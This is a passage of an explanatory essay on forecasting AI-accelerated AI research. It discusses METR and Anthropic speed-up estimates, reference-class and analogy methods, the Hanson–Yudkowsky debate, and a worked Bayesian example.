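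The employees' figure of 12 is the least reliable. It comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made their tasks take 19% longer. In the follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first experiment now finished tasks 18% sooner with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. The true gain could be much larger, because the study probably missed many of the developers and tasks that benefited most.

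Even when people judge their speed correctly, the value of their work may rise less than their speed. In a METR survey (2026), participants said AI made them three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and crude answer options, and thought the results were weak evidence about risk.

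Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines productivity more strictly. A fourfold gain would mean AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's employees had reached this level when the company reported a fourfold gain earlier in 2026.

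Yet doubling the overall pace may require a very large gain in labour, if AI has in fact done so. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding. Capabilities grow through better software and larger training runs. If the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, software has to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to increase by roughly the square of that figure. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the increase at 4 to 9 times. She thinks it may now be about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and sustaining it takes ever more labour.

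Kwa's method would require an increase of only about 3.5 for a twofold speed-up in research. The difference shows how little one can infer about the underlying work from a single overall figure. Cotra's figure of 10 is close to the employees' 12, but both are too uncertain for the agreement to be strong confirmation.

If METR is right about AI's role, its finding is some evidence on whether labour can replace experiments. With labour and computing equally important and a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of software progress. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times would then require more chips for experiments as well, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted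 the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Do METR and Anthropic disagree?

In April 2026, Anthropic described the AI-driven acceleration of its progress as "well short of" a sustained doubling in pace. In its August risk report, it again concluded that its models hadn't reached that threshold. In September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In November, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times.

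These numbers conflict less than they seem to. METR's twofold figure includes acceleration from every cause, while Anthropic's threshold includes only acceleration due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is compatible with Anthropic's September figure but short of a doubling.

The threshold can also mean different things. Cotra says the current version requires the overall pace to be twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause. She concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. On a stricter reading, in which AI alone must double the pace, METR's central estimates fall slightly short. The uncertainty in those estimates is much larger than the gap between these readings.

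Part of the difference is timing, because METR's analysis included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz reports that including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR and Anthropic disagree about the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

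### Features that none of the cases shares

A company could copy AI researchers, whereas in the population loop every new inventor took a generation to raise and educate. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. But early copies might think very inefficiently. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

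A company could also move copies of an AI system to a new task almost immediately, which wasn't possible with Lancashire's handloom weavers or a spinning jenny. But this wouldn't help with a task the system couldn't do, however many copies the company moved to it.

Finally, AI researchers and their experiments would run on the same chips. An extra AI researcher uses computing power that could have run an experiment, whereas an extra spinner in a cotton town didn't take a loom away from a weaver. Suppose a company uses a fifth of its chips to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments. If it doubles the number of researchers without buying more chips, the computing power for experiments falls by a quarter, and the amount per researcher falls by more than half. More efficient software would ease this tradeoff.

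## How well forecasting by analogy works

No historical case matches AI research on every point, so forecasts based on these cases rely on imperfect analogies. Researchers have tested how well people predict from analogies, mostly on questions whose answers soon become known, such as how a strike will end or what a railway will cost. Analogies can improve such forecasts, but much depends on how people choose the cases.

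### Structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over water. For each conflict, the experts chose from a short list of possible outcomes.

The experts made some forecasts by unaided judgement. For others, they listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each case's outcome to one on the list of possible outcomes. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, for example by taking the outcome of the case an expert had rated most similar. Having an administrator do this made it harder for experts to settle on an answer first and use the cases only to defend it.

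| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | about 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts who knew at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Letting experts work together didn't help, and confidence wasn't a sign of accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a related study experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt sure about and 41% of the 35 they felt unsure about. These samples are too small to show that confidence makes forecasts worse.

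The 60% figure needs some caution because experts were not randomly assigned to know more cases, and those who did may simply have been better forecasters. The figure also applies to experts with direct experience of similar cases, which nobody has when forecasting an intelligence explosion. People have direct experience of chip design or AI-assisted research, but not of a research loop that runs without people.

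Acting out a conflict may be a better way to forecast its outcome than looking for similar conflicts. INFORMS reports that role-playing reduced forecasting errors by 47% and structured analogies by about 21%, from 68% of forecasts to 54%. But according to Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, just thinking about each side's role brought no improvement. Imagined companies such as SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp are closer to thinking about roles than to acting them out. Forecasters would probably learn more from a trial in which real research teams worked with far fewer chips, or far more AI help, than from another thought experiment.

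### Reference classes

A more statistical method starts from the outcomes of a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and then adjusts for the details of the new case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979. Kahneman later called it the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the case itself.

Kahneman's best-known example was his own mistake. In the 1970s he belonged to an Israeli team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. The members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years.

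The size of the adjustment should depend on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past:

forecast = class average + c × (own estimate − class average)

Here c is the correlation between earlier estimates and actual results. If teams that finished took eight years on average, the new team estimates two years, and c is 0.2, the forecast is 8 − 0.2 × 6, or 6.8 years. The forecast would equal the team's estimate if c were 1 and the eight-year average if c were 0.

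Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a planning tool. In 2004 the base estimate for a second tram line in Edinburgh was £255 million. Among 46 comparable rail projects, half had gone over budget by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. From these figures Flyvbjerg could estimate, without knowing what would go wrong in Edinburgh, that a budget of £357 million had about an even chance of being enough and £400 million about a four-in-five chance.

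The method works best with many cases because a few can mislead. If half of 46 projects have some outcome, the usual margin of error for the true share is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Hanson's history of world output contains only two transitions to faster growth. Even if only 30% of comparable changes in how people live had sped up growth, two chosen at random would both have done so 9% of the time. Hanson's two were included because growth sped up, so they aren't a random sample.

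The past cases also have to resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble one another. This is roughly true of railway projects, which have similar contracts, engineers and political pressures. It is hard to say the same of an AI laboratory, a cotton mill and a population of early farmers.

### Metaphors and judgement

Analogies can also influence people who never meant to use them as evidence. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an invented city and suggest what to do. In one version of the experiment, the texts differed in a single word. Among people who read that crime was a "beast" ravaging the city, 71% proposed more law enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read that it was a "virus", who were more likely to propose social reforms. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had affected them. Most pointed to the crime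 statistics, which were the same in both texts.

The effect hasn't replicated reliably. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that added a text without a metaphor and, in two of them, asked for people's preferences before they read anything. They found no difference between the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and that the metaphor still had an effect once they updated their materials to allow for this.

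A single word can probably sway some readers under some conditions, but the original 17-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size. "Explosion" and "country of geniuses" might influence readers similarly, though the crime experiments asked people to choose policies rather than make forecasts.

### What makes an analogy strong

The philosopher Mary Hesse explained in the 1960s why only some similarities support a prediction. She listed the features of the source in one column and those of the target in another. She called the similarities between the columns "horizontal" relations and the causal links within each column "vertical" relations. A shared feature supports the prediction only if it helped to cause the outcome in the source and no known difference between the source and target removes something essential to that cause.

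Thomas Reid argued for life on other planets by pointing to many similarities between them and the Earth (horizontal relations), but he had no good vertical relation linking those shared features to life.

Paul Bartha, a philosopher who developed Hesse's approach, sets two tests for an analogy. The arguer must state how the known features are connected to the outcome in the source, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. A difference that would break the connection defeats the argument, however many similarities there are.

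The tests apply to the claim that AI will take decades to raise productivity because electricity did. If electricity raised productivity slowly because owners were reluctant to rebuild their factories, as Paul David argued, the analogy is fairly strong for a hospital or a car plant, which would also have to reorganise before AI could change much. It is weak for an AI company's own software research, where little would have to be rebuilt. Calling electricity and AI "general-purpose technologies" adds nothing to the analogy without an explanation of what about such technologies caused the delay.

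Gentner reports that people drawing analogies prefer to carry over systems of relations linked by causes or mathematics, and care less about isolated similarities. This habit is useful, but it can make a well-connected story persuasive even when its causes are wrong. For example, the loop from people to ideas to food explains population growth neatly, but the evidence for it is still ambiguous.

### The dispute of 2008

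Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about method almost as much as about AI. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to keep using its tools to improve those same tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He then gave a similar real case. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without becoming radically more productive. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small team of AI minds would be different.

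In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". He had good reason to object under Hesse's criterion, because people using Engelbart's tools still had to think at their usual speed, and an AI that did the research would remove that limit. But his objection does not refute Hanson's point about small insights. If progress depends on thousands of them, a single AI system would have to produce them all itself or wait for others to do so.

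In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky divides problems into three kinds. In the first, people understand each part precisely enough to calculate the result in advance, as engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one. In the second, many past cases share the same causes and people tend to be too optimistic, so the outside view does better. In the third, the causes change. He thought both precise calculation and the outside view fail there, and that the best anyone can do is reason about the causes and accept only rough conclusions that the evidence clearly favours.

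Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law. Human engineers produced it, and they all think at about the same speed. He expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster took over their work, however long the old trend had lasted. He wouldn't say by how much, or whether growth would still be exponential.

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson argued that every comparison leaves out some details and that the right ones to keep depend on the question, so he rejected the choice between surface analogies and causal models. A hammer's weight matters if you have to carry it, and its length and conductivity matter if you hold it up in a thunderstorm. Comparing a hammer to a mask is silly if you have to carry it but sensible if you want something to hang on a wall. He argued that economists' concepts of growth and innovation suit the question about AI because thousands of researchers had tested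 them on many different events over decades.

Yudkowsky replied that people have to draw the boundary around a group before they can learn anything from it. He said that calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He contrasted two people who predict that hemlock will kill Socrates, one who has seen others drink it and die, and one who knows how it acts on nerves and muscles and could make the prediction without having seen a death. A commenter complained that this compares a five-year-old's reasoning with a graduate's, and that the real question is how much anyone knows about the mechanism; in 2008, nobody knew very much about it in the case of AI.

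In the mailing-list discussion *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) suggested a reference class for events that supposedly resemble nothing else. Researchers could collect past predictions of such events and count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that if the right class isn't obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

He later called this problem "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. His own class, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, contained two earlier changes, from lifeless matter to life and from evolution to human design. The same post quotes the opposing warning that people usually defend the inside view by explaining why their case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom. Both complaints are fair, because choosing a class of two enormous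 changes settles the answer in advance, and so does declaring that no past case is relevant.

Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore wanted different evidence. Hanson would have given more weight to a theory that had explained many other events, and he had suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against historical growth curves. Yudkowsky wanted a causal account that still held after the causes of the old trend had changed. Neither claimed to be certain, and Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his sequence of growth modes would not continue.

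Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most directly over whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. By late 2026 this hadn't happened. If it never does, that will be very weak evidence for Hanson's method, because a 1% forecast implies a 99% chance of that outcome and a 10% forecast implies a 90% chance. Hanson also guessed that computer copies of human brains would arrive before directly programmed AI. Instead, companies trained AI systems on enormous amounts of data, which fits neither description well.

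### A low prior, and a reason to leave it

Erdil and Besiroglu use both approaches to ask whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. They begin with electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers, none of which noticeably accelerated growth. A forecaster who knew only that AI was another important technology should therefore think explosive growth very unlikely. They accept this argument for nearly every other technology, including fusion power.

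Erdil and Besiroglu think AI that can do most or all human work differs from technologies such as fusion because it would remove the limit on labour. Labour is one of the most important inputs to production, but societies can't produce more workers by reinvesting their output, as they can with machines or power stations. Fusion would provide more energy, which people already know how to expand. With the limit on labour removed, most standard growth models predict explosive growth, or at least allow it for plausible parameter values. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the record of past technologies is "very unlikely" to be what prevents an explosion.

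This meets Bartha's first test well, since it names the cause that kept growth steady. The second test is harder to meet, because economists developed these models in a world where labour was always scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that applying them to full automation takes them beyond the conditions in which anyone has checked them. The agreement among models also counts for less because many share the same assumptions about how inputs combine. If some tasks always need people, labour for those tasks stays scarce and can still limit growth.

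Erdil and Besiroglu also try a second class, made up of past accelerations in growth. Since the agricultural era, growth rates have risen by about 1.5 factors of ten, or roughly 30-fold, before one major bottleneck appeared, the slowdown in population growth. Treating one bottleneck per 1.5 factors of ten as the typical rate, they calculate the chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold again:

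1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

A rate based on one event is extremely uncertain. They then lower this figure after looking at particular bottlenecks. For example, energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up land could expand more than fiftyfold.

Taking all the arguments together, they think it unreasonable to put the probability of a growth explosion below 20% if AI that can do most or all jobs arrives. They also warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each obstacle as if the obstacles were independent. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will probably help overcome several obstacles at once.

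### One question, two reference classes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two forecasters want the probability that AI able to do most jobs will lead to explosive growth. They turn their reference classes into starting probabilities with Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record so that a short record never gives 0% or 100%. With s successes in n cases, the probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

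Ana chooses major technologies since 1870. She counts 18, none of which caused explosive growth, so she starts at 1/20, or 5%. Ben chooses changes in how people make a living. He counts farming and industry, both of which brought much faster growth, so he starts at 3/4, or 75%.

Then the first industries to replace nearly all their workers with AI triple their output within a few years. Both forecasters judge this four times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Each converts their probability to odds, multiplies by four and converts back. Ana's odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, and Ben's from 3:1 to 12:1.

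| Strength of the evidence | Ana | Ben | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 75% | 70 |
| 4 times as likely | 17% | 92% | 75 |
| 19 times as likely | 50% | 98% | 48 |
| 100 times as likely | 84% | 99.7% | 16 |

The same evidence has slightly widened the gap between them in percentage points. Ben's odds are still 57 times Ana's, as they were at the start, because both multiplied their odds by the same number. The entire final gap comes from their choice of reference class. Very strong evidence would bring their percentages together, but it might arrive only once growth is already exploding.

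Even if Ana and Ben also disagree about the evidence, their choice of class can matter more. Suppose Ana thinks the news is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, and Ben thinks it is eight times as likely. Ana ends at 10% and Ben at 96%, so his odds are 228 times hers. Their choice of class contributes a factor of 57, and their disagreement about the evidence a factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, the choice of class accounts for about three quarters of the gap.

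Ben's reference class is also suspect, because he remembered farming and industry for the rise in growth that followed them. If he adds four other great changes that didn't speed growth up much, perhaps including writing and metalworking, growth sped up in only two of six cases, and his starting probability is 3/8, or 38%. This cuts his odds by a factor of five, more than the evidence had raised them.

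Ana can make a different mistake by counting the argument about labour twice. The argument is a good reason to raise her 5%, though to reach even odds she would have to find it 19 times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. But a forecaster who has already chosen Ben's class because AI replaces labour can't count the argument again as new evidence.

Someone who finds both classes plausible can take a weighted average of their starting probabilities. With equal weights, the average is 40%, and the evidence, which multiplies the odds by four, raises it to 73%. With 80% of the weight on Ana's class, the probability starts at 19% and rises to 48%. The weights are still a matter of judgement, but stating them lets other people see where the forecast came from.

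### Using an analogy in a forecast

The experiments and the worked example suggest the following procedure.

1. Write down the question and its possible outcomes before looking for cases. "Will software efficiency double faster each time, with a fixed number of chips?" is better than "Will AI explode?"
2. List as many cases as possible, including some that point the other way. Define the class without mentioning the outcome, or it will contain only successes.
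3. For each case, state what caused the outcome and check whether the same cause is present in AI research. The table comparing the cases on feedback, bottlenecks, returns and loop time is a place to start. Drop a case if a known difference breaks the causal link.
4. Work out a starting probability from at least two reasonable classes, and publish the weight given to each. If the answers are far apart, report the range.
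5. Update on evidence that played no part in choosing the classes.
6. Name the observation that would show the analogy had stopped working, and keep checking for it. For the 1960 population forecast, it was the fall in birth rates as countries grew richer.
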